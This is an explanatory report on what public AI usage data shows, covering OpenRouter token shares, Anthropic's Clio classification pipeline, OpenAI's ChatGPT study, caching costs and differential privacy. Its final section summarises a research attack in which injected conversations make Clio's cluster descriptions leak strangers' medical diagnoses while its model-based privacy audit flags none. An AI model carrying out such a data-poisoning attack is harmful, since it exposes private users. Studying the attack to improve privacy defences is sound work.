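# What public usage data shows about how AI is deployed

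## What usage data is and who publishes it

Usage data are records of what people and software send to AI models after release, and of what the models send back. These are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and generate text in reply. Every company that handles this traffic keeps some record of it, if only for billing, and since 2024 several have published summaries. Outsiders depend largely on these summaries to learn what people do with AI from day to day, because benchmark scores only show how well a model does on a test. Each summary is partial because its publisher can count only the traffic that passes through its own systems.

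### One request, from the user to the model and back

When a programmer asks a coding tool why a web page loads slowly, the tool adds its own standing instructions and some of the programmer's files to the question. It sends all of this to a model through an API, the interface used by software rather than by a person in a chat window. Suppose the tool's maker buys its AI through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models through one interface and one bill. OpenRouter advertises more than 500 models and more than 80 providers, the companies whose computers run the models. The tool's maker picks the model, and OpenRouter's software picks the provider. A request for Claude Opus 5, a model developed by the AI company Anthropic, can go to Anthropic's own computers, Google's cloud or Amazon's. The reply returns by the same route.

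Any company along the way could keep a copy. The tool's maker is best placed to do so, since it knows the programmer's account, the original question and what the programmer did with the answer. The full text also passes through OpenRouter, which says it stores neither prompts nor replies unless the customer opts in or the content looks like child sexual abuse material. OpenRouter does log metadata for every request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) lists the time, the model, the provider, the amount of text, the delay, whether the user cancelled, and whether the request involved tool calls (a model's requests for other software to do something, such as run code or search). The provider has its own retention rules, which OpenRouter publishes, but they do not affect where OpenRouter routes a request.

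Whether a developer can see how its model is used depends on whose computers run the model. Anthropic can log requests to its own API (usually called its first-party API). It previously could not see requests to the same model on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many developers' models. An AWS help article, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, says that it does not, because developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models. AWS has since made exceptions. Under the settings described in AWS's *Data retention*, customers can have AWS keep none of their data, but certain models are available only to customers who let AWS retain their data and share it with the developer. In *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, the security analysts at Securosis objected that regulated and European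 companies had chosen Bedrock because of the old guarantee.

Who can log a model's usage also depends on who has its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so every request must go through the developer or a partner it has chosen. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. If a bank runs a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers ("self-hosting"), only the bank could log those requests, and DeepSeek would not know about them. Developers of open-weight models may therefore know less about how their models are used than OpenRouter does.

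A channel is a route by which requests reach a model. Besides marketplaces, the main channels are chat apps, coding tools, first-party APIs, cloud platforms such as Bedrock, and self-hosting. No public dataset covers all of them.

### Tokens

Most of these logs count text in tokens, the units in which models process text and providers bill for it. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Input tokens, or prompt tokens, are everything sent to the model: the programmer's question, the tool's instructions, the files, and any earlier turns of the conversation. The tool normally has to resend those earlier turns each time because the model doesn't retain them. Providers often store the processed form of text they expect to receive again, and charge less when it is reused. Tokens reused this way are called cached tokens.

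Output tokens, also called completion tokens, are the tokens a model generates. Reasoning models generate intermediate working before the answer, and the tokens in that working count as output even if the user never sees them.

Suppose the programmer's question is 20 words long, or 27 tokens. The instructions and files might add 15,000 tokens of input, and the model might use 2,000 tokens for reasoning and 400 for its answer. The programmer typed only 27 of the roughly 17,400 tokens this adds to OpenRouter's total, which counts both input and output.

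### Marketplace counts

The token counts that journalists and researchers quote come largely from OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* is a live web page that ranks models by the tokens they processed over the past day, week and month. It also has charts of things such as developers' market shares, programming languages and the apps that send the most traffic. Anyone with an OpenRouter key can get the underlying counts. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* describes a dataset, available through the company's datasets API, with one row per model per day back to 1 January 2025. The dataset lists the 50 models that processed the most tokens each day and combines the rest in a final row, so readers can calculate any listed model's share of the total.

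OpenRouter also publishes a weekly newsletter, *Inferred*. Each issue covers one theme, and a recent one was about why some customers were still using an old version of Claude. A monthly report covers token volume, prices and similar totals. According to OpenRouter, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used the company's request counts to measure how widely models spread, and economists at MIT and Boston University have used its data to study how customers substitute one model for another.

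*State of AI*, which OpenRouter wrote with the investment firm a16z, is more detailed than any of these regular releases. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed metadata on billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They never saw the text of the prompts or replies, so for the chapters on what people use models for, they relied on labels that OpenRouter's software had given to a random sample of about 0.25% of them. They took a user's country from the billing address, which can be wrong when a multinational pays for all its offices from one account.

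OpenRouter's totals also give a simple measure of growth. The platform carried 7.18 trillion tokens in the week to 24 November 2025 and 210 trillion in the week to 22 November 2026, a 29-fold rise, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Other reports are consistent with this. a16z's announcement of the study, *State of AI*, put the platform's traffic in late November 2025 at more than a trillion tokens a day. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) gives 790 trillion for October 2026, nearly 25 times the January figure. Traffic in January must therefore also have been about a trillion tokens a day, so nearly all of the growth came after that month.

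OpenRouter's growth does not show how much AI use grew overall. OpenRouter was a small channel when the year began. By a16z's figures, OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, about eight times OpenRouter's volume. A marketplace can multiply its traffic by drawing customers away from other channels, and the totals do not separate this shift from new use.

### Company reports

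A developer that runs its own chat app has the text of conversations, at least for a time, and can describe their content in much more detail than a marketplace that logs only metadata. The published reports use automated sorting so that analysts see totals rather than individual chats.

Anthropic has published its Economic Index every few months since February 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes its two basic sources as the Claude.ai chat app, which covers consumers, and the first-party API, which mostly covers businesses. A later edition, on the spring of 2026, also covers Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and Cowork, an agent for office work. The Index partly overlaps with OpenRouter's data. If OpenRouter sends the programmer's request to Anthropic's own API, the request may appear in both companies' figures. If OpenRouter sends it to Amazon instead, only OpenRouter counts it, because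 the Index includes only API traffic that comes to Anthropic directly.

Until the spring 2026 edition, each Economic Index report drew on a seven-day sample of conversations. Anthropic now samples a share of conversations continuously. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax. Some differences between the earlier reports may likewise reflect which week Anthropic sampled.

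OpenAI's main publication of this kind is a working paper by its economists and David Deming of Harvard, summarised in *How people are using ChatGPT*. They used automated tools to sort 1.5 million conversations going back to ChatGPT's launch, and no researcher read the messages. The study covers only consumer plans, so it leaves out the API and the versions that companies buy for their staff. Microsoft has published a comparable report on Copilot, its consumer assistant, using 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025.

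### Public chat collections

In a few cases outsiders can read the conversations themselves. The best-known collection is WildChat, for which Wenting Zhao and colleagues gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish what they typed. Any researcher can download, read and reclassify its roughly one million conversations, which nobody outside the companies can do with the material behind the Economic Index or the ChatGPT study. But WildChat's users are an unusual group, since they came for a free chatbot and were willing to have their conversations published. Collections like this are also released once and perhaps updated, so they don't track use from month to month.

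### Surveys, spending and downloads

Surveys, spending figures and download counts often stand in for usage data, though each of them records something else.

A survey records what people say about themselves. In 2026, Anthropic ran one and linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions involved management tasks. Managers seem to use Claude for things other than managing, so a reader with only the survey would probably guess wrong about what managers use Claude for.

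Spending and use can diverge when prices change. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reported that paid token use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold between the week of 5 January and the week of 16 November 2026, while spending rose only 7.6-fold. The average price of a token fell by 83% over that period, so an analyst with only spending data would have seen about a sixth of the growth in use.

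Download counts exist only for open-weight models, and they record how often somebody copied the files from a public library such as Hugging Face. A single copy may serve millions of requests or never be used.

### From 2024 to late 2026

The public record is short. WildChat came out in May 2024. That December, OpenAI released the full version of o1, which Aubakirova and colleagues call the first widely adopted reasoning model. Since then, the reasoning text that such models generate has increased token counts. OpenRouter's downloadable series starts on January 1, 2025, and the first Economic Index came out that February.

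Two of the larger company reports appeared in September 2025: OpenAI's ChatGPT study and a new edition of the Index, which Anthropic (2025) published on the 15th. OpenRouter and a16z released *State of AI* on 4 December, and Microsoft's Copilot report came out the same month.

On 15 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on usage from the previous November. The fifth report in the series, listed on Anthropic's *Economic Research* page as *Learning curves*, covered February. By the edition on spring 2026, the company had changed its methods because it had decided that chat transcripts no longer gave a full picture, now that so many sessions were long tasks that Claude carried out largely by itself.

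The sources also differ in how current they are. OpenRouter's daily counts are available as soon as the day ends, and its summary of October 2026 was out by mid-November. Anthropic published its data for November 2025 about two months later. The newest figures in OpenAI's study are for July 2025, when OpenRouter's weekly traffic was a small fraction of what it is now.

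## What a token share measures

A token share is the fraction of a channel's tokens that a model, company, country or task accounts for over a stated period. If a marketplace carries 200 trillion tokens in a week and one company's models process 50 trillion of them, the company's token share for that week is 25%. OpenRouter's public rankings and the study by Aubakirova and colleagues both count input and output tokens together.

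Shares of the same traffic can also be measured in requests (a message to a model and its reply), conversations (a whole chat or agent session), users (people or accounts), or dollars paid by customers. News reports sometimes confuse these units. Yicai Global ranks models by "call volume", and a call is ordinarily a request, but the 210 trillion in its article are tokens. That would be 150 billion calls if the average request had 1,400 tokens, or about 5 billion if it had 40,000.

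A token share also depends on which traffic is counted. The paid-use figures that EconoTimes reported exclude free models, OpenRouter's internal accounts, resellers and customers who bring their own API keys. A model that its developer gives away for a month could therefore top the public rankings and have no share of paid tokens.

### One agent's task and one short chat

Token counts and request counts differ most for agents. An agent is a model running in a loop. It reads the task, calls a tool, receives the result and decides what to do next. The agent's software resends everything at each step. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) lists the contents of each prompt as the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the files the agent has read and the history of every tool call so far.

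Suppose the first request has C tokens of input, and each step adds d tokens, made up of the model's last reply and the tool's result. The second request then has C + d tokens, the third has C + 2d, and the last of k requests has C + (k − 1)d. The input for the whole task adds up to

kC + dk(k − 1)/2.

With C = 10,000, d = 2,000 and k = 30, the first term is 300,000 and the second is 870,000, so the task uses 1.17 million input tokens. The final prompt, which contains everything the agent has read, is 68,000 tokens long. Each of those tokens appears in the total about 17 times on average. If the model writes 400 tokens at each step, output adds 12,000 tokens, or 1% of the total. OpenRouter found about the same share for agents in September 2026.

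The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the steps from 30 to 60 would raise the input three and a half times, to 4.14 million tokens. Diogo (2026), in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, concludes that cost also grows quadratically with the length of a session. An agent that summarises or drops old history would use fewer tokens than the formula gives.

Suppose a person asks a chatbot four questions of 50 tokens each and gets answers of 300 tokens each. The app adds 500 tokens of instructions. Chat apps also resend the history, so the formula still applies, with C = 550, d = 350 and k = 4. It gives 4,300 input tokens, and the answers bring the total to 5,500. The agent's task used about 215 times as many. These numbers are invented, but the gap is realistic. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), puts a typical chat at a few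 thousand tokens at most and says one agent task uses as many tokens as a hundred chats.

### Caching cuts the price but not the count

Most of the agent's input is text the provider has just processed. Only 68,000 of the 1.17 million input tokens are new, so a perfect cache could serve the other 94%. Real caches come close to this, since OpenRouter found that cached tokens made up just under 90% of all agentic tokens in September 2026, up from about 60% in January. New prompt tokens were still the majority in traffic from people.

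Cached tokens cost much less than fresh ones. In October 2026, a million tokens on Claude Sonnet 5 cost $2 as fresh input, $10 as output and 20 cents as cached input. At those prices, the agent's 1.18 million tokens cost about 48 cents with a perfect cache and $2.46 with none, ignoring the extra fee some providers charge for storing text the first time. The chat costs about 2 cents without caching. The agent's task uses 215 times as many tokens as the chat, but with a perfect cache it costs only 23 times as much.

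The share of tokens that are cached depends on how it is averaged. 凤凰网's article gives two figures from the same OpenRouter data on agents. a16z's figure, which pools all the tokens, is more than 85%, while the original post's figure, which averages across requests, is nearly 70%. The first request of a task has little or nothing in the cache, while later ones are long and almost entirely cached. If one request has 1,000 tokens with none cached and another has 59,000 with 95% cached, the average of the two percentages is 47.5%, but 93% of the 60,000 tokens are cached.

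### One day of traffic in seven units

Suppose one programmer runs ten of these agent tasks on model A in a day, while 1,000 people each have one of these short chats with model B. Both models have the same prices as Sonnet 5, and the agent makes one tool call at every step except the last.

| Unit | Model A (agent tasks) | Model B (chats) | Model A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11.8 million | 5.5 million | 68% |
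| Output tokens | 120,000 | 1.2 million | 9% |
| Requests | 300 | 4,000 | 7% |
| Conversations or tasks | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Users | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Dollars | $4.76 | $20.60 | 19% |
| Tool calls | 290 | 0 | 100% |

Model A would rank first by tokens, with two-thirds of the market, because of one customer, but model B would lead by requests, conversations, users or dollars.

One unit doesn't convert into another at a fixed rate. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a count from OpenRouter of 97.5 million requests within four weeks. Those requests would total 0.13 trillion tokens if they were like the ones in the chat, or 3.8 trillion if they were like the agent's.

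### Token share and dollar share: the CLSA estimate

A country's models can have very different shares of tokens and spending. The broker CLSA estimated that Chinese models had about 65% of tokens on OpenRouter in September 2026 but 30% of dollars, while American models had 31% of tokens and 70% of dollars, according to 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026), a Chinese report on CLSA's note.

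These shares imply a relative price. Chinese models earned 30% of the dollars on 65% of the tokens, while all other models earned 70% of the dollars on 35% of the tokens. A token from a Chinese model therefore brought in, on average, about 23% as much as one from another model ((30/65) ÷ (70/35) ≈ 0.23). Against American models alone the figure is 20%, which fits CLSA's own estimate that Chinese models sell at about an 80% discount.

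This is an average over everything customers sent, and it can differ a lot from the gap in list prices. Suppose two models have the same list prices, but one is used mostly for agents with well-cached prompts and the other mostly for chats. The first will earn less per token.

In January, Chinese models had 22% of tokens and 6% of dollars, which puts their price per token at 23% of other models' price. By September, their token share had tripled while their relative price had barely changed. The shift in token share alone lowered the platform's average price. If other models' tokens cost 1 unit and Chinese models' cost 0.23, the average falls from 0.83 in January to 0.50 in September, a drop of 40%, without any company changing a price. Part of the 83% fall in the average price of paid tokens between January and November therefore probably came from customers moving to cheaper models. Something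 similar may have happened on another marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that the average price per token there fell by 23.2% in August, as open-weight models took the majority of tokens.

Company rankings also depend on whether usage is measured in dollars or tokens. In September, Anthropic had the largest share of spending on OpenRouter at 28%, followed by OpenAI at 27%, while DeepSeek had 7.1%. By tokens, DeepSeek's models held the top two places in the week to 22 November, for the fifth week running, according to Yicai Global. The dates are two months apart, but timing is unlikely to explain most of a difference this large.

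Growth rates also depend on whether usage is measured in tokens or spending. CLSA found that spending on Chinese models had risen 27-fold since January while their tokens rose 67-fold. It saw this as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, argued in late November that the effect was fading, because spending on OpenRouter had stopped growing. Both can be right, since CLSA looked at Chinese models over nine months and Kedrosky looked at the whole platform in the autumn.

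EconoTimes reports that in the latest four-week comparison, paid tokens rose 39% while spending did not grow, so the average price fell by about 28%. It also reports that OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity, or how strongly use responds to price, dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. At an elasticity of 1, lower prices leave spending unchanged, while at zero they would reduce spending because customers would buy no more tokens. Kedrosky describes the measure as approaching zero, but the fourth-quarter value is closer to 1.

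### Reasoning models and longer requests

Aubakirova and colleagues found that reasoning models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from almost nothing in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. They reported this under the heading "Reasoning Models Now Represent Half of All Usage". Usage here means tokens, and half of the tokens may not be half of the requests. For example, if the average request uses 9,000 tokens with a reasoning model and 3,000 with any other model, then reasoning models that process half of all tokens answer only a quarter of requests.

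The study counted every token that went through a reasoning model, including the user's prompt, so the finding doesn't mean that half of the tokens were reasoning. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, while the average completion grew from about 150 tokens to 400. Completions, including their reasoning, were therefore only about 6% of the tokens in an average request at the end of the period. Most of the tokens counted as reasoning models' usage must have been text that people and software sent to the models.

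Token totals also rise when requests get longer, even if the number of requests stays the same. Growth in the average prompt and completion alone would have nearly quadrupled OpenRouter's tokens. Programming accounts for most of that growth. Requests to write or debug code often had more than 20,000 input tokens, while prompts in other categories were short and grew little.

Averages like these are a poor guide to the typical request. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the median request is no longer a simple question, but they report mean lengths. If a quarter of requests had 20,000-token prompts and the rest had 1,300-token prompts, the mean would be about 6,000 tokens, but the median would be 1,300. The study would need to publish the distribution of lengths to settle this.

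### Different tokenizers

The amount of text in a token varies somewhat between models, because developers design their own tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Three quarters of a word is only a rule of thumb, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* warns that the count varies by model. OpenRouter counts tokens with each model's own tokenizer, according to its *Usage Accounting*. It therefore warns in its documentation for the app rankings that its token counts are not directly comparable between apps whose traffic goes to different providers.

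If one model's tokenizer produced 20% more tokens than another's from the same text, and customers sent both models the same text, the first would have 54.5% of their combined tokens. An error of that size could reverse a close ranking, but it could not produce the gap between 65% of tokens and 30% of dollars. Tokenizers can also distort trends, because a developer's token count changes when a new version uses a different tokenizer, even if customers do the same work as before.

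### Which unit suits which question

**Computing load.** Tokens track computing load better than the other published units do, but the usual total is a rough guide. Diogo argues that rereading an agent's history costs the provider close to nothing. If so, new input and output tokens are a better measure than all tokens, and counting only those lowers model A's share in the example above from 68% to 13%. EconoTimes also points out that different models can need different amounts of hardware for the same number of tokens. An estimate of computing load would therefore have to weight each model's tokens by the computing they require, which the public rankings do not include.

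Dollar figures measure revenue directly. Multiplying tokens by list prices gives a poor estimate because caching brings what customers pay well below the advertised price, as Aubakirova and colleagues found. OpenRouter's dollar figures cover only spending on OpenRouter, so they leave out subscriptions and purchases made directly from a developer.

The number of people who use a model has to come from counts of users, not tokens. OpenRouter's customers are often companies that build apps, and a single account may serve a million people. A developer with its own chat app can get much closer to the number of users by counting accounts. But an agent that answers a shop's emails affects every customer who writes in, and a count of the model's users would include none of them.

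The tool call is the natural unit for measuring what models do, as opposed to what they write. *State of AI* charts tool use by the share of tokens in requests that ended in a tool call, so one long request can count for more than several short ones. Counting calls would fix that, but it would still give reading a file the same weight as deleting one.

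## How conversations are classified without people reading them

Token and request counts don't show what a conversation was about. Classifying it requires a person or software to read the text, which may contain names, illnesses or business secrets. Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter use software to read it, an approach called privacy-preserving analysis. Their methods differ, so the same piece of work can get three different labels.

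### How Clio turns chats into categories

Anthropic's system is the best documented. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works and includes its main prompts. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights.

To describe general use, the team drew one million conversations at random from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 17 and 24 October 2024, with each conversation equally likely to be chosen. To compare languages, they instead drew Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations those replies came from. This made a conversation with 30 replies up to 30 times as likely to be chosen as one with a single reply, so percentages from the two samples are not strictly comparable.

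**Extraction.** A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku) reads each transcript and answers set questions about it, such as what the user is asking for. Each answer is called a "facet". Some facets are scores or categories, and ordinary software computes simple facets such as the number of turns. Open-ended answers can be at most two sentences long, and the prompt tells the model to leave out names, places and other proper nouns. Later steps use these answers instead of the transcript.

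Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that places it as a point in space. Summaries with similar meanings are close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. Anthropic keeps k secret because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated abuse they could commit before it formed its own cluster.

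To name each cluster, Clio has a larger model read 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, then write a short description and a name of at most ten words. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model also rates each description for privacy, from 1 (could identify a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes any that score 1 or 2.

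Clustering can produce thousands of groups, so Claude sorts them into successively broader ones until there are a few dozen at the top. Analysts browse the resulting hierarchy as a map or a tree.

Clio's descriptions lose much of their detail as the categories get broader. One user in WildChat, the public collection of chats, asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Clio put this in a cluster about developing language models, then in one about machine learning, and finally in the top category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". That category also included a question about which concepts are metaphysically real.

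These privacy rules apply to research. For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

### Clio's error rates

To check Clio's accuracy, reviewers at Anthropic read 200 transcripts and judged 96% of their summaries accurate. Half of the transcripts were random and half came from conversations that safety software had flagged. Among the random transcripts, the figure was 93%. Most of the errors came from long conversations about several topics, where the summary left some requests out. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

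Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole process on 19,476 invented chats in 15 languages, whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language. It fell to 84% on a similar set of chats about harmful topics, partly because some categories overlapped.

The 94% figure probably overstates Clio's accuracy on real conversations. Claude wrote the test conversations from assigned topics, and real ones stray from their topic more. The team also gave Clio the 20 categories in advance, whereas in normal use it has to generate them.

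The published figures cover only what conversations are about. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's mood were not validated in the original study. If Claude is asked for a criticism of every conversation, it will find one even where it behaved well. The naming prompts also favour descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

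Anthropic wrote this guidance for three outside research groups, which ran their own questions through Clio in 2026 on about 250,000 conversations each. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a poorly worded question could misrepresent the conversations, and nobody could catch the mistake by reading them. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them.

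Two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a type of conversation is, and clusters to see what each category contains.

### Fixed labels in the ChatGPT study

OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), used fixed categories from the start. The sample was about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to the HBS AI Institute. Software removed personal information from the messages, and then five classifiers labelled them. Each classifier was a language model given a question and a list of permitted answers. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that the lists contain up to 333 labels.

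A message such as "make it shorter" means little by itself, so the classifiers also received up to ten preceding messages, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Because they label individual messages, one conversation can get several labels, while Clio puts it in a single cluster. This matters for the roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations that, by Anthropic's estimate, covered more than one topic in May 2026. Fixed lists of labels can't reveal a use that nobody thought to include.

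The researchers validated the classifiers on WildChat, according to Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of studies. This meant they did not have to read private messages. But a classifier that does well on WildChat may do worse on ChatGPT conversations, as Anthropic's partners found with Claude conversations.

Researchers compared ChatGPT use across jobs and education levels through a "data clean room", a secure system that runs only pre-approved queries. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. Researchers could learn how people in a large occupation used ChatGPT without seeing any individual's job alongside their messages.

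### OpenRouter's first 1,000 characters

Aubakirova and colleagues used labels from Google's commercial text classifier, which OpenRouter runs on its 0.25% sample. The sample includes only customers who have agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier reads only up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or roughly 170 words, and returns subjects with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The study dropped labels that scored below 0.5 and mapped the rest to categories such as programming, roleplay and translation.

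Google's service classifies text by subject, which may differ from the task the user wants done. For example, it could classify a request to translate a football report as sport. Mapping Google's labels to types of use involves further choices, such as counting everything labeled "Adult" as roleplay.

The confidence cut-off can also change the shares. Suppose 60 of 100 prompts are about programming and 40 are roleplay. If 90% of the programming prompts pass the cut-off but only 45% of the roleplay prompts do, 54 and 18 remain, and programming's share rises from 60% to 75%. The study's description of the classifier includes the caveat that a fixed taxonomy can miss new kinds of use, but it gives no error rate.

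### One request under three methods

Suppose a programmer who maintains a pharmacy's website asks a coding agent to find out why the prescriptions page is slow, fix it, and write an email to the pharmacists about the change. The agent calls a model 30 times. The ChatGPT study and the 2024 Clio results both leave out API traffic, but suppose each method could record this session.

Clio would summarize the whole transcript in a sentence or two about fixing a slow web page. The summary might leave out the email. Even if the summary mentioned it, Clio would assign the session to only one cluster, probably one about debugging websites.

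The ChatGPT study's method would probably label the programmer's one message as programming. If the programmer had asked for the email in a second message, that message would probably count as writing. The session would then count as half programming and half writing, even though the email took perhaps one of the agent's 30 steps.

If a programmer's session with an agent produced 30 requests, OpenRouter would see them as separate. Each request has a 0.25% chance of being sampled, so only about one such session in 14 would be sampled at all. An agent's requests normally open with a system prompt, the tool's standing instructions, which can run to thousands of words. Aubakirova and colleagues don't specify whether OpenRouter removes these instructions before classification. If it doesn't, the classifier never reaches the programmer's words.

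The label would then depend on how the tool's maker began the instructions. If they start by describing a coding assistant, the label will be programming, even if the user asked for a poem. If they start by giving the assistant a name and a personality, the label could be roleplay. A page of general rules about tone might not reach 0.5 on any subject, and the request would drop out.

| | Clio | ChatGPT study | OpenRouter |
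|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | The whole session | Each message from the user | Each sampled request |
| Text the classifier sees | Full transcript | The message and up to ten before it | First 1,000 characters |
| Likely label | Debugging websites | Programming | Depends on the tool's instructions |
| Labels per session | 1 | 1, or 2 if the email is a separate request | Usually none |

### How errors inflate a rare category

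Small error rates matter little for common categories, but they can swamp rare ones. Let p be a category's true share of conversations, s the fraction of its members that the classifier finds, and f the fraction of all other conversations that it wrongly adds. The measured share is then

q = ps + (1 − p)f.

Clio categorized 94% of invented chats correctly, so 0.94 is a plausible value for s. If the other 6% were spread evenly over the 19 wrong categories, each category would wrongly receive about 0.32% of the conversations that belong elsewhere.

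Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%) belong to a rare category. The classifier correctly labels 940 of them and wrongly adds about 3,150 others. The measured share is then 0.41%, about four times the true share, and 77% of the conversations it puts in the category don't belong there. At the same error rates, a category with a true share of 20% would be measured at 19.1%, which is close enough for most purposes.

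Errors also make growth look smaller than it is. If the rare category doubled to 0.2%, its measured share would rise only from 0.41% to 0.50%, an apparent increase of 23%.

An analyst who knew s and f could correct the figure by solving the equation for p, but the result depends heavily on f. With a measured share of 0.41%, assuming that f is 0.2% gives a true share of 0.22%, while assuming 0.4% gives 0.01%. Reviewers would have to read a great many conversations to tell these two values of f apart. Even if f were 3%, a check of 100 random conversations, as many as Anthropic's reviewers read, would find no false positives about one time in 20.

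In practice, classification errors tend to occur between similar categories, so they will most affect a rare category that resembles a common one.

### Heuristic protections and differential privacy

Clio's privacy protections are heuristic, meaning they seem to work in tests but carry no mathematical guarantee. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw transcripts contained private information. After the summary step the figure was about 1.5%, and the final cluster descriptions contained none. A model made these judgements too, and it had been right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

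Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Urania* that this approach depends on models following instructions such as "do not include any proper nouns", and that future models may do this less well. Tamkin and colleagues had already acknowledged that formal guarantees are hard to apply to a system that produces rich descriptions.

The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy. It limits how much any one record can affect what gets published. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

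Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, leaving aside δ, a tiny allowance for failure. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1.

Adding random noise to a published count can limit what it reveals about any one conversation. Suppose a cluster has 60 conversations including yours, or 59 without it. Before publishing the count, the company adds a random whole number n, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|n|). The chance of publishing 62 is proportional to e^(−2ε) if your conversation is included and e^(−3ε) if it isn't. The ratio of these chances is e^ε, the largest that any published number can give. Somebody who already knew about the other 59 conversations would still learn little about yours.

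Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, applies differential privacy to summaries of chats. It finds the cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a preset list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the cluster's description. That model never receives the conversations or their summaries, so it can't repeat private details from them. The ε values of the three noisy steps add up to the ε of the whole system, and the privacy guarantee holds whatever the models output.

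The guarantee covers a single conversation rather than a person, so for someone with ten conversations in the data, the effective ε can be ten times as large. Descriptions built from keywords can also miss things, and Annamalai and colleagues point to a substantial loss of usefulness, including poorer coverage of topics. Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), however, reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. These findings are compatible because each summary can read well even if the full set leaves topics out. By November 2026, Google had used Urania to study what people ask its image generator, Nano Banana, to do.

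### An attack on Clio and Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues showed that Clio's privacy layers can all fail at once, though they attacked a copy they ran themselves, not Anthropic's live system. The attacker adds conversations written to make Clio reveal part of a stranger's chat in a published description. A minimum cluster size gives little protection if most of the conversations in the cluster are the attacker's.

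The team mixed 100 invented medical chats into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the diagnosis. When Clio ran on Claude models, the strongest version of the attack found the correct diagnosis for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing without Clio's output. In a more cautious version, the attacker named a diagnosis only when a description contained one, which happened for 17% of targets, and was right every time. When Clio ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker named a diagnosis for 65% of targets, and 98% of those answers were correct.

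Larger datasets made the attack harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, again with Claude models.

Across all the models tested, Clio's privacy audit flagged none of the 163 descriptions that gave away a diagnosis, and it gave more than half of them the top score. The auditing model's rationale was that age, gender and common symptoms identify nobody, which is true of each alone but not of the combination.

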